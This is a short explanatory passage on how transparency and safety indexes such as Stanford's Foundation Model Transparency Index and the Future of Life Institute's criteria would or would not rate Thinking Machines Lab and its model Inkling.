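The December 2025 edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on 100 indicators, but Thinking Machines Lab is not among the 13 companies listed in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The lab had no model to score at the time.

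Artificial Analysis includes a section for its Openness Index (2025) on its page about the Thinking Machines model Inkling. The index measures how available a model is and how much its developer discloses about methods and data, so a dangerous model with public weights and thorough documentation could score very well. The C+ that the AI Accountability Lab gave Inkling's training-data summary likewise applies only to that document, not to the lab's safety practices.

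The Future of Life Institute's criteria still suggest how the lab might fare. None of the 37 indicators is for infrastructure research as such. The lab could expect some credit for using outside testers and supporting external safety research. It would lose points for keeping its model spec private and not signing the EU's Code of Practice. The indicator on whether a company prevents fine-tuning from disabling safeguards would be difficult for the lab because fine-tuning is its main product.

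A grade would not settle whether Thinking Machines Lab is committed to safety, because the institute relies mostly on public information and companies' own answers. It acknowledges that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice. The lab may also remain unrated for a while, since its models are not among the most capable. But the institute publishes the questionnaire it sends to companies, so the lab could answer it without being invited. The questions cover whistleblowing, the use of unreleased models inside the company, and any financial ties to outside testers.
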